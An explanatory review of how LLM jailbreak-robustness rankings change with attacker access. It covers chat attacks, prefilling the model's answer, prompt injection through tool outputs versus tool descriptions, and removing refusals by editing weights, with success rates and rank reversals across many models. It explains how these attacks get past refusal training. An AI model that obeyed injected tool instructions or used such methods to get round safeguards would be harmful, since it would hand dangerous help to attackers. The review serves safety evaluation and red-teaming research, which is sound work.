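# Does the Safest Model Stay Safest? How Robustness Rankings Change with the Attacker's Access

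## Access tiers, attack success rates and how to count a reversal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from so much text that they pick up dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a poison or break into a server. Developers add safeguards to stop models from sharing it. Researchers attack those safeguards, count how often the attacks work, and often publish the counts as a ranking of models from most to least robust. Most published counts come from attacks that only send the model messages, but some attackers can do much more. They may be able to write the first words of the model's answer, train the model further, or change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A model that ranks first against messages may or may not keep that rank against these attackers.

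### Refusal training

Most comparisons test a safeguard called refusal training. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one according to a set of probabilities. Before any safety training, the model has learned only to continue text, and it will often continue a harmful request with a helpful answer. Developers then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they score its answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough training, the model is far more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal than with an answer, and once it has begun to refuse, it usually continues.

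The training makes harmful answers less likely, sometimes very unlikely, but not necessarily impossible. It isn't designed to erase the knowledge behind them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. A second language model classified none of the answers as harmful when they sampled one per request. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one answer classified as harmful.

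Developers have safeguards besides refusal, such as a filter outside the model that reads the conversation and can block it, or training that removes dangerous knowledge from the model. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse) treat safety and refusal as the same thing.

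### The four access tiers

An attacker's access tier is the set of things that the attacker can do to the model. It helps to distinguish four.

The weakest tier is chat-only access, also called black-box access, in which the attacker can only send messages and read replies. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) specifies that such an attacker has no access to the model's parameters (its weights), training data or internal states, and no control over how the model selects words. Everyone with a chatbot account has this much access. Attacks at this tier rely on wording alone but can still be elaborate. For example, an attacker can have another language model rewrite a request repeatedly until one version works.

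With prefill access, the attacker also writes the start of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. This helps the attacker more than it might seem to, because refusal training works largely through the opening words. Programmers have mostly used prefill for harmless purposes, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains how to achieve these results, and avoid needless refusals, without prefill, because the company's service rejects requests that end in a prefilled answer for Claude 4.6 and later models. It still accepts them for earlier models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, allows prefill through a beta feature, described in its *Chat Completions API* documentation, that forces the answer to begin with text the customer chooses.

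Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without going through a provider. People who do this control all the text the model continues from, including text presented as the model's own answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that exploit this control on open-weight models from Llama 3 to GLM-4.7.

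Fine-tuning access is the ability to train the model further on one's own examples. Some providers sell this as a service, in which they keep the weights, run the training and can screen the examples. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its self-serve platform. In May 2026 it stopped admitting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. On January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

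Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a private copy of an open-weight model, and companies compete to make this easy. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock fine-tunes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Chinese model Qwen3 32B for customers, according to AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs*. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, with the full weights available for download, and also offered fine-tuning through its own service.

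Weight-level access means having a copy of the model's parameters, or weights. An attacker with this access can change the weights, through fine-tuning or direct editing, or change the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. Researchers call both kinds of attack tampering attacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has weight-level access to it. For a closed model, only some of the developer's staff and anyone who steals the weights have it.

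Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune, prefill and chat, so for that person each tier includes the weaker ones. This may not be true for customers of a provider's service, since a company could sell fine-tuning and still refuse prefill. A filter outside the model protects it only as long as the provider runs both, and someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filter out. The tier a comparison should use therefore depends on how people get access to the model.

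### Attack success rate, judge and attack budget

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which researchers got the model to give a harmful answer. A lower rate means a more robust model. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If 49 attempts at a request fail and the 50th works, the request can still count as a full success.

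A judge decides which answers count as harmful help. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple program that searches the answer for typical refusal phrases. Its decisions stand in for a definition of harm, which researchers often don't write down.

The attack budget is what the attacker spends on each model in attempts, tuning and computation. Attempts alone can move the rate a long way. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

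1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts on the same model. Real attempts are rarely independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation is more an illustration than a forecast. Two models can appear to differ only because one of them faced more attempts, or because the judge misread its style of answer.

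Now suppose that model A has an attack success rate of 10%, model B has 20%, and someone ranks A above B. People rank models in order to choose between them or regulate them, so the ranking has to hold not only in this experiment but also for requests that nobody has tried yet. Chouldechova and colleagues make this wider claim precise by asking for a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, what population of harmful requests the test set represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. Each measured rate is then an estimate of the probability that a request from this population, attacked under these conditions, leads to a real success. To rank A above B is to claim that A's probability is lower.

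The comparison makes sense only if the two probabilities are of the same kind. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical example of a new treatment whose two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. That difference does not show that the new treatment is better, because patients were followed for different lengths of time.

The access tier should count as one of the attacker's conditions. The published framework covers attacks by prompting, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that attacks through weights or fine-tuning need a different setup, but the framework's logic extends to them fairly easily. "A is more robust than B" is a separate claim at each tier. Evidence that A is more robust under chat attacks is at best indirect evidence about fine-tuning, until someone shows that models tend to keep the same order across tiers.

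### Three things that stronger access can do to a ranking

Attackers with chat-only access try a test set of 100 harmful requests on each of three invented models. They succeed on 10 requests with Ash, 20 with Birch and 40 with Cedar. If the attackers get stronger access, these success rates should rise, because attackers who can do more can usually still do what they did before. The last three columns show three ways the rates could rise.

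| | Chat-only access | Stronger access: uniform rise | Stronger access: collapse | Stronger access: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10% | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| Birch | 20% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Cedar | 40% | 70% | 96% | 60% |
| Reversed pairs | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Pairwise reversal rate | | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In the uniform rise, every model's attack success rate goes up by 30 points and the order holds. The chat results made all three models look safer than they are, but the safest model still had the best result. In the collapse, all three end up close to 100%, each separated from the next by a single request, so it no longer matters much which one a buyer picks. A strong enough attack will always produce this pattern, since no rate can go above 100%. A very weak attack similarly bunches the models together, with every rate near zero.

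The reversal is the harmful pattern. Ash is the most robust of the three models when attackers have only chat access and the least robust when they have the weights, so a company that chose it for its chat results and then published the weights would have made the worst choice of the three.

Only the order of the models is needed to count reversals. A pair of models reverses if one has the lower success rate at the first tier and the other has the lower rate at the second. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three models give three pairs. The pairwise reversal rate is the number of reversed pairs divided by the total number of pairs. In the last column, Ash has changed places with both Birch and Cedar, and Birch is still ahead of Cedar, so the rate is two out of three, or 67%.

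Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, uses the same counts on a different scale. It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. For the last column this gives (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. If no two models tie, tau equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the exact opposite of the other. Two unrelated orders give a tau of zero on average, which corresponds to a reversal rate of 50%, so a 50% rate indicates no more agreement than one would expect by chance.

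Both measures ignore the size of the gaps between models. In the collapse column, Ash and Birch change places because of one request in 100, which counts as much as the swap in the reversal column, where Ash goes from 10 points ahead of Birch to 30 points behind. A reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the success rates. Both measures are also coarse when there are few models. With three, tau can take only four values, and one swap moves the reversal rate by 33 points.

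For scale, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared rankings of six models under 12 versions of the judge's instructions and found an average tau of 0.89, equivalent to less than one reversed pair out of 15.

### The same hostile text in two places

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, applied the pairwise measure to 13 models. They studied prompt injection, an attack on agents, which are language models that work with tools such as an email account or a banking system. In prompt injection, a third party rather than the user hides instructions in something the agent reads, hoping the agent will carry them out.

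The experiment varies where an attack enters the model's input but keeps the access tier fixed. In both conditions the attacker controls the text of one tool, and never prefills an answer, fine-tunes the model or edits a weight. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence on whether a chat ranking holds under weight-level access. But it has a clean design and an explicit count of reversals, and few comparisons of models have both.

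Sakib and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with hostile goals in four simulated settings (banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work). They gave each agent a tool that the attacker controls. In one condition, they put the hostile text in the tool's output, which the agent reads after using the tool. In the other, they put exactly the same text in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing any tool. Tasks, goals and available tools stayed the same. A program, rather than a judge model, checked the agent's actions and the final state of the simulation to determine whether the attacker's goal was met.

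Averaged over the four settings, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) reversed when the text moved from tool output to tool description, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.10. The interval includes 50%, the value for shuffled models, so the 13 models' ranking on tool outputs was almost no guide to their ranking on tool descriptions. The reversal rate ranged from 38.5% in travel booking to 57.7% in office work.

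Some models changed rank sharply between the two attack routes. Against Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 8.8% of attacks succeeded through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions, which moved it from second safest to last. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the success rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%, which moved it from second-to-last to third. A recount from the detailed results in the paper's appendix shows that Gemini-3-Flash is in 11 of the 35 reversed pairs and GPT-4.1 is in 9, including the pair the two models form together. Without these two models, 16 of the remaining 55 pairs still reverse, or 29%.

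In 18 of the 35 reversals, the two models were at least 10 points apart in both conditions, so roughly half of the reversals would matter to someone choosing between the two models on either set of results. Others began as near-ties. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, were a fraction of a point apart on tool outputs, so their order there meant little.

Sakib and colleagues also measured how much a tester would underestimate each model's risk by testing tool outputs alone, compared with taking the worse of the two placements. The mean underestimate was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) accounted for most of the mean.

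The direction of the changes explains how both findings can hold. Most of the models were already more vulnerable through tool outputs, so testing those alone missed little or nothing. But these models improved by very different amounts when the text moved to the description. GPT-4.1 improved by 48 points and DeepSeek-V3 by about 4. Such unequal improvements change the ranking without adding to the underestimate. Ranking each model by its worse placement also produces fewer changes. Between the tool-output ranking and this worst-case ranking, 15 of the 78 pairs reversed, or 19.2%.

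Chance does not plausibly explain the overall pattern. Over 6,830 attack attempts, a statistical model that let the effect of placement vary between language models fitted far better than one that assumed the same effect for all. Each language model's weaker spot was also fairly stable across settings. When the researchers used three settings to predict it for the fourth, they were right in 76.9% of cases, though with only 13 models the interval is wide (59.6% to 92.3%).

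The main doubt concerns the attack text, because nearly all the results come from a single template, and they varied even more with the attacker's specific goal than with the placement. In a small repetition outside AgentDojo, with four models and 160 runs, Gemini-3-Flash again did much worse on tool descriptions and GPT-4.1 on tool outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been weaker on tool outputs in the main experiment, was weaker on descriptions, where 75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25% on outputs. The evidence that the order of models depends on the placement looks solid, but it is less clear which placement is worse for a given model.

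Sakib and colleagues then made the same comparison with defences in place, using three models and the banking tasks. Repeating the user's instruction to the agent cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 51.1% of the time without this defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack of both kinds, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

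## Comparing models under chat attacks and under prefilled answers

A prefill of a single sentence can be enough to change which of two models is safer.

### What a prefill changes

At each step t, a model gives every possible next token y_t a probability that depends on the user's request x and on everything in the answer so far:

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

In a chat, the model draws every token itself, beginning with P(y_1 | x), where refusal training has made a refusal the likely opening. With a prefill, the first k tokens, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, come from the attacker, and the model draws its first token from

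P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The request and the weights are the same as before, but the model is now continuing an answer that has already begun to comply, so it is much less likely to refuse. The formula depends on the earlier tokens but not on who wrote them.

A simplification shows why this can reorder models. Suppose that every answer opens with either compliance or refusal, and that an answer that opens with a refusal never turns harmful. Then

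P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

A chat test measures the probability that a model opens compliantly multiplied by the probability that it then continues harmfully, while a prefill test measures roughly the second probability alone. Suppose model A opens compliantly 1% of the time and then continues harmfully 90% of the time, while model B's figures are 5% and 40%. In chat, A gives harmful answers to 0.9% of requests and B to 2%, so A looks safer. With a prefill, the rates are 90% and 40%, so B looks safer. One probability can be low while the other is high, so only experiments can show whether the two are correlated across models.

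### Six large open-weight models

Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published enough data for a comparison in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026). They tested 50 open-weight models with 23 prefill strategies, none of them tailored to a particular model. Their main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

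For each request, the researchers wrote five variants of each of the 23 strategies, or 115 prefilled answers in total. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did. To give the attacker the same number of attempts without prefill, they sent each plain request 115 times, divided the answers into 23 groups of five, and reported the best group. Two judge models, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, evaluated each answer without the prefill. An answer counted only if both judges rated it harmful and GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated its helpfulness at least four out of five.

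The table gives the results for six large models. The last column counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the 23 strategies worked.

| Model (developer) | Without prefill | Rank | Best prefill strategy | Rank | Any prefill strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 0.6% | 1= | 90.5% | 4 | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.6% | 1= | 32.4% | 1 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct (Alibaba) | 5.6% | 3 | 87.2% | 3 | 97.2% |
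| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 7.8% | 4 | 91.6% | 5 | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 15.6% | 5 | 73.7% | 2 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 0528 version (DeepSeek) | 53.6% | 6 | 96.1% | 6 | 99.4% |

The paper does not count reversals, but in its tables 4 of the 15 model pairs (27%) reverse between plain requests and the best prefill strategy. Another pair, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking, ties without prefill because each model complied with one of the 179 requests.

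GLM-4.7 is in three of the four reversed pairs. It did 8 to 15 points worse than GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain requests, but 13 to 18 points better than all three with prefills. Someone choosing among these four models would choose differently depending on which column they read. The fourth reversal, between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, is much weaker evidence because only six requests separate the two models with prefills.

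In the last column, five of the six models are between 96% and 100%, about the same as copies of some of these models with refusal edited out of their weights. Six pairs of models reverse order in this column, more than before, but the models in each pair are within 4 points of each other under prefill. Only Qwen3-Next Thinking is still clearly separate from the rest.

Throughout the table, the condition without prefill is chat access with no attack, because the researchers sent the requests undisguised. A model that refuses plain requests may still comply with cleverly worded ones, so these four reversals do not yet show that prefilling would change a ranking based on chat attacks.

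### Prefilling the reasoning or the final answer

GPT-OSS-120B has the largest change in the table, and that change depends on where the attacker puts the prefilled text. Like most recent models, the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. An attacker can prefill the reasoning, or leave it empty and prefill the answer.

When the researchers prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, their best strategy succeeded on 17.3% of requests. The model usually continued by explaining why the request was not allowed, then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the success rate rose to 90.5%, because the model no longer had a reasoning stage in which to change course. A tester who prefilled only the reasoning would have ranked GPT-OSS-120B the safest of the six models and found two reversals instead of four.

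DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 96.1% when the researchers prefilled its reasoning and 66.5% when they skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer. Neither placement is the harder test for every model. An attacker who holds the weights can try both, so a fair comparison should test both on each model. The published results do not do this for all six models. The newer Qwen models mostly reasoned even when instructed to skip it.

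The reversals involving GPT-OSS-120B also depend on which baseline is used. With its reasoning left empty and no prefill, the model gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests, compared with 0.6% in normal use. The lower figure is the right baseline for comparing access tiers, since a chat user cannot switch off the reasoning. Comparing against the higher figure isolates the effect of the prefilled text. With the 14.5% baseline, there are still four reversals, but the tie disappears, and a reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking replaces the one between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct. The new pair is only two requests apart under prefill.

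The attacker's effort matters at least as much as where the attack text is placed. Averaged over the six models, the most effective strategy succeeded on 73.7% of requests and one of the simplest on 19.6%. FAR.AI's researchers also wrote prefills for two particular models. The one for GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.8 points, compared with 10 to 54 points for the general strategies used with empty reasoning. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early after the prefill raised it to 83.8%.

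That last figure is higher than GLM-4.7's 73.7%, but this doesn't show that GLM-4.7 is safer, because nobody wrote a tailored prefill for GLM-4.7. Qwen3-Next Thinking ranks first against general-purpose prefills, but it may not keep that rank against an attacker who studies the model.

### Models that look alike at one tier and different at the other

Many of the other models in the study show no clear reversal, but the size of the gaps between them changes a great deal.

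Alibaba released its 2507 generation of Qwen3 in separate "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and "Instruct" versions, which do not. Without prefill, the largest Thinking model gave harmful answers to 1.1% of requests and the largest Instruct model to 0.6%, a difference of one request. With the best prefill strategy, the rates were 43.0% for the Thinking model and 87.7% for the Instruct model. This difference was not visible in the chat results because both rates were close to zero.

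Meta's Llama 3 models show the opposite. The rates of the eight instruction-tuned models ranged from 23.5% to 67.0% without prefill and from 87.2% to 94.4% with it. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, was 41 points safer than the smallest on plain requests and 4 points less safe under prefill. The large model's advantage essentially disappeared, although the order of the two models technically reversed.

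Larger models were not generally more robust to prefill attacks in this study. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they seemed less robust, as the share of requests on which at least one prefill strategy worked rose from 69.8% for the smallest model to 84.4% for the largest.

### The model that complied least and gave in most

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) reported a reversal among three much smaller models. They used a single judge model and requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B each refused more than 93% of the time, and Qwen3-8B complied least. The researchers then tried three simple prefills on the first 100 requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rates were 99% for Qwen3-8B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 22% for Gemma-7B.

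The reversal between Qwen and Llama depends on which prefill is used. With the standard prefill alone, the attack worked on 61% of requests for Qwen and 75% for Llama, so Qwen was still safer. A slightly different version raised Qwen's rate to 98%. The researchers suspect that a prefill works better when it resembles the way the model normally writes. The reversal between Qwen and Gemma is better supported, since the standard prefill already puts Qwen's rate about 40 points above Gemma's.

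Gemma often began to comply and then refused, sometimes breaking off in the middle of an incoherent sentence. In the simplified formula, Gemma's second factor is low. The test without an attack could not detect this, because all three models rarely complied and their compliance rates differed by less than seven percentage points.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also tried an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the user's message. An attacker needs access to the weights to find the string, but only a chat window to send it. The attack hardly worked on Llama or Gemma, and Qwen was again the most vulnerable. Qwen therefore fell from first place even without a prefill, so the access tier doesn't explain the whole change. Refusal rates on plain requests were a poor guide to how these models behaved under attack.

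### The same text in the message and in the answer

Researchers have to attack the models in both conditions to separate the effect of access from the effect of being attacked. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 open-weight models from 13 families in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a January study from Huawei. For each request, they wrote a milder and a stronger version of a short text that imitates a model starting to work on the request. They placed the text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. A single judge, Qwen3Guard, classified every answer nine times, and they used the majority classification.

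Adding the texts to the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 points when models reasoned first and by 5.0 points when they did not. Placing the same texts at the start of the model's answer raised it by 34.6 and 41.4 points, so the difference comes from their position. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to judge what users write but seldom teaches them to question the beginning of their own answers. They also offer a short mathematical argument, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because it assumes that the last few tokens receive nearly all of the model's attention.

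The paper gives detailed rates for both positions for nine of the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 9,236 requests that includes many already written as jailbreaks. All nine models reasoned before answering, and the tests used the stronger version of the text.

| Model | Text in the user's message | Text at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 10.5% |
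| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 10.7% | 36.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 39.1% |

By a count from these figures, 13 of the 36 model pairs (36%) reverse, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.28. This is better evidence about access tiers than the FAR.AI count because the models faced an attack in both columns, with the same wording each time.

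Most of the reversals are small, though. Seven of the nine models are within 9 points of each other in the prefill column, and only two of the 13 reversed pairs have a gap of at least 5 points in both columns. Both pairs include Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model that drops from fourth safest to last. The two safest models swap places but stay far ahead of the rest. A buyer could therefore have used the chat column to find the top two models, but it would have helped very little in ranking the other seven.

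Seed-OSS-36B also has the most extreme result in the study, rising from 0.6% without a prefill to 96.5% with one. Li, Zhen and colleagues do not name the test set, but these rates fit AdvBench, where they would be 3 and 502 of the 520 requests. Two of the other four sets have only 200 harmful requests, too few to produce a rate of 0.6%, and the remaining two contain so many jailbreaks that such a low rate is unlikely.

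### Why the two studies disagree about GPT-OSS

The Huawei researchers ranked all 32 models by their worst result under any of these attacks, averaged over five test sets. GPT-OSS-20B came first, Qwen3-Next Thinking second and GPT-OSS-120B third. Qwen3-Next Thinking also ranked high in FAR.AI's tests, but GPT-OSS-120B ranked below GLM-4.7 and both Qwen3-Next models under the most effective prefill.

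Both studies found that GPT-OSS-120B resists a prefill much better if it can still reason. On AdvBench, the stronger Huawei text succeeded on none of the requests when it prefilled the model's reasoning and on 35.2% when it prefilled the final answer. The studies differ on how often a prefill succeeds when the model cannot reason first, with 35.2% in the Huawei study and 90.5% in the other.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

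- Li, Zhen and colleagues used two prefill texts, while the FAR.AI figure is the best of 23 strategies with five variants each.
- The Huawei prefill went straight into the final answer, with no empty reasoning stage in front of it. FAR.AI's researchers tried that arrangement too and reached 77.7%, so it accounts for perhaps 13 points of the difference.
- The requests were different, and so were the judges. The Huawei study used only one of the two judges that FAR.AI combined.

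Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The larger number of strategies is probably the main reason for the gap, because success rates vary widely between strategies and requiring two judges to agree should lower FAR.AI's figure. If so, both rankings can be right, but for different attackers. GPT-OSS-120B would be among the safest models against someone who tries one or two standard prefills, but far from the safest against someone who tries many.

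### Reasoning helps against prefills and can hurt without them

Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so the same weights can be tested both ways. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that reasoning usually made these models less safe when there was no prefill. On SORRY-Bench, four of them produced harmful text for an average of 16.3% of requests with reasoning and 9.3% without. With the stronger prefill, reasoning made the models safer on average, lowering the attack's success rate by 5.8 percentage points across all the models and test sets.

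The FAR.AI tables show the same pattern in the original Qwen3 models. In six of the seven sizes, the model was less safe with reasoning than without it on plain requests, but safer under the best prefill. With reasoning, for example, Qwen3-14B went from 16.2% on plain requests to 55.3% under the best prefill, compared with 3.9% to 89.4% without it.

The scoring partly explains this. Both groups count an answer as harmful if the reasoning contains harmful content, even when the final answer is a refusal, so a model that reasons has more opportunities to fail. This rule makes sense for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning might prefer to score only the final answer, and could then find that reasoning models have a smaller disadvantage on plain requests.

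### Models behind a provider's service

Huawei's researchers also tested seven commercial models through the providers' own interfaces. On AdvBench, the prefill text raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 83.9% for one of Google's two Gemini 3 models and from 1.5% to 75.8% for the other (the paper's text and table disagree about which is which). The rate for DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1.7% to 59.6% through the interface that officially supports prefill. Through a second DeepSeek interface, which fills in gaps in a text, the rate was 40.6% without the attack and 93.5% with it. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 8%.

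If DeepSeek is counted once, through its prefill interface, 11 of the 21 pairs of models reverse order, about as many as chance would produce. But the models in those 11 pairs were less than 2 points apart without the prefill text, so their original order meant little. More usefully, the prefill text divides the services into two groups that plain requests did not separate.

It is less clear that the models themselves divide in this way. According to *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo do not support prefill. GPT-5.2 probably received the text as an earlier message and then started a fresh answer. Its 0.2% therefore reflects how OpenAI's service works and is little evidence of how the model would respond if someone could prefill it. Grok's service returned error messages from a separate safety system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did accept prefills,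 so its 3.5% is a real result at this tier, though filters outside the model may have blocked some attacks.

Li, Hu and colleagues restricted their own test to six models that accept prefills, and they compared prefills with full chat jailbreaks. The models are old now, but few studies have this design. One of the chat attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep revising the message, and the researchers' strongest prefill attack revises the prefill in the same way. According to a judge model, the rates were:

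| Model | PAIR (chat) | Optimised prefill | ReNeLLM (chat) | ReNeLLM with optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.9% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 39.0% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.2% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.8% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |

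Between PAIR and the optimised prefill, 2 of the 15 model pairs switch order. One is DeepSeek V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are 0.4 points apart under prefill. The other is the two Claude models, where the prefill was less effective than PAIR against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's answers often stopped after a few words, so the researchers suspected a filter outside the model.

When the attacker combines a chat attack with a prefilled answer, the chat ranking of the six models barely changes, and even the Claude reversal disappears. ReNeLLM, another chat attack, rewrites requests automatically and ranks the models in the same order as PAIR. Adding the optimised prefill to ReNeLLM raises every rate but swaps only DeepSeek V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by a tenth of a point. Adding a simple fixed prefill swaps no pair. The combined attack is the better measure of prefill access, because anyone who can write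 the start of the answer can also write the message.

### A chat defence under prefill

Further training can also change a model's rank, and a defence designed for one tier may carry over to the next by different amounts in different models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a training method mainly against chat attacks, but also tests it on five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The training cut the average success rate of prefills from 49.6% to 21.7%, a large improvement for a threat that the method did not target. On Llama3-8B, however, prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time after the training, while the overall average implies a rate of only about 6% for the other four models.

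## Comparing models after fine-tuning and weight editing

An attacker who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing the weights. Editing needs no further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the earlier discovery behind this method, which is that a model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Removing this difference from the weights leaves a model that works much as before but rarely refuses.

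### Three large models with refusal edited out

The clearest reversal at this tier comes from FAR.AI's prefill study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. The researchers also tested edited copies of three of the study's six large models, sending each copy the 179 ClearHarm requests five times without a prefill.

| Model | Plain requests, original model | Plain requests, edited copy |
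|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% (1 request) | 98.3% (176 requests) |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% (1 request) | 78.2% (140 requests) |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% (10 requests) | 91.6% (164 requests) |

Before the weight edit, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking tied for safest, ahead of Qwen3-Next Instruct. After it, GPT-OSS-120B came last, 20 points behind Qwen3-Next Thinking, which was still safer than Qwen3-Next Instruct.

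The reversal with Qwen3-Next Instruct depends on only nine requests in one column and twelve in the other, but each gap is larger than chance in the choice of requests would usually produce. The attack budget doesn't explain the reversal either, since both columns allow about five attempts per request.

These three models rank in the same order under the best prefill strategy as they do after the weight edit, so a prefill test would have predicted the ranking after the edit better than a chat test. With only three models, though, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

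The comparison also covers only one set of requests, and a different edit of the same model might work better or worse. The chat column includes no jailbreaks, though GPT-OSS-120B also seems robust to them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tried five chat strategies on four open-weight models, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 31.2%, compared with 39.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, 45.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and 62.5% for Qwen3-8B. One strategy still succeeded on 72% of the harmful tasks. The test included neither Qwen3-Next model, so nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-120B is more robust to jailbreaks than they are.

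FAR.AI's researchers had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of successful answers to test whether an edited model gives better harmful answers than a prefilled one, not to rank edited models. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% for Qwen Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen Thinking. Of the three edited models, GPT-OSS-120B complied most often, but its answers were usually less clear, complete or detailed than those an attacker could get from the same model with a prefill. A ranking that accounted for answer quality might put the three models closer together.

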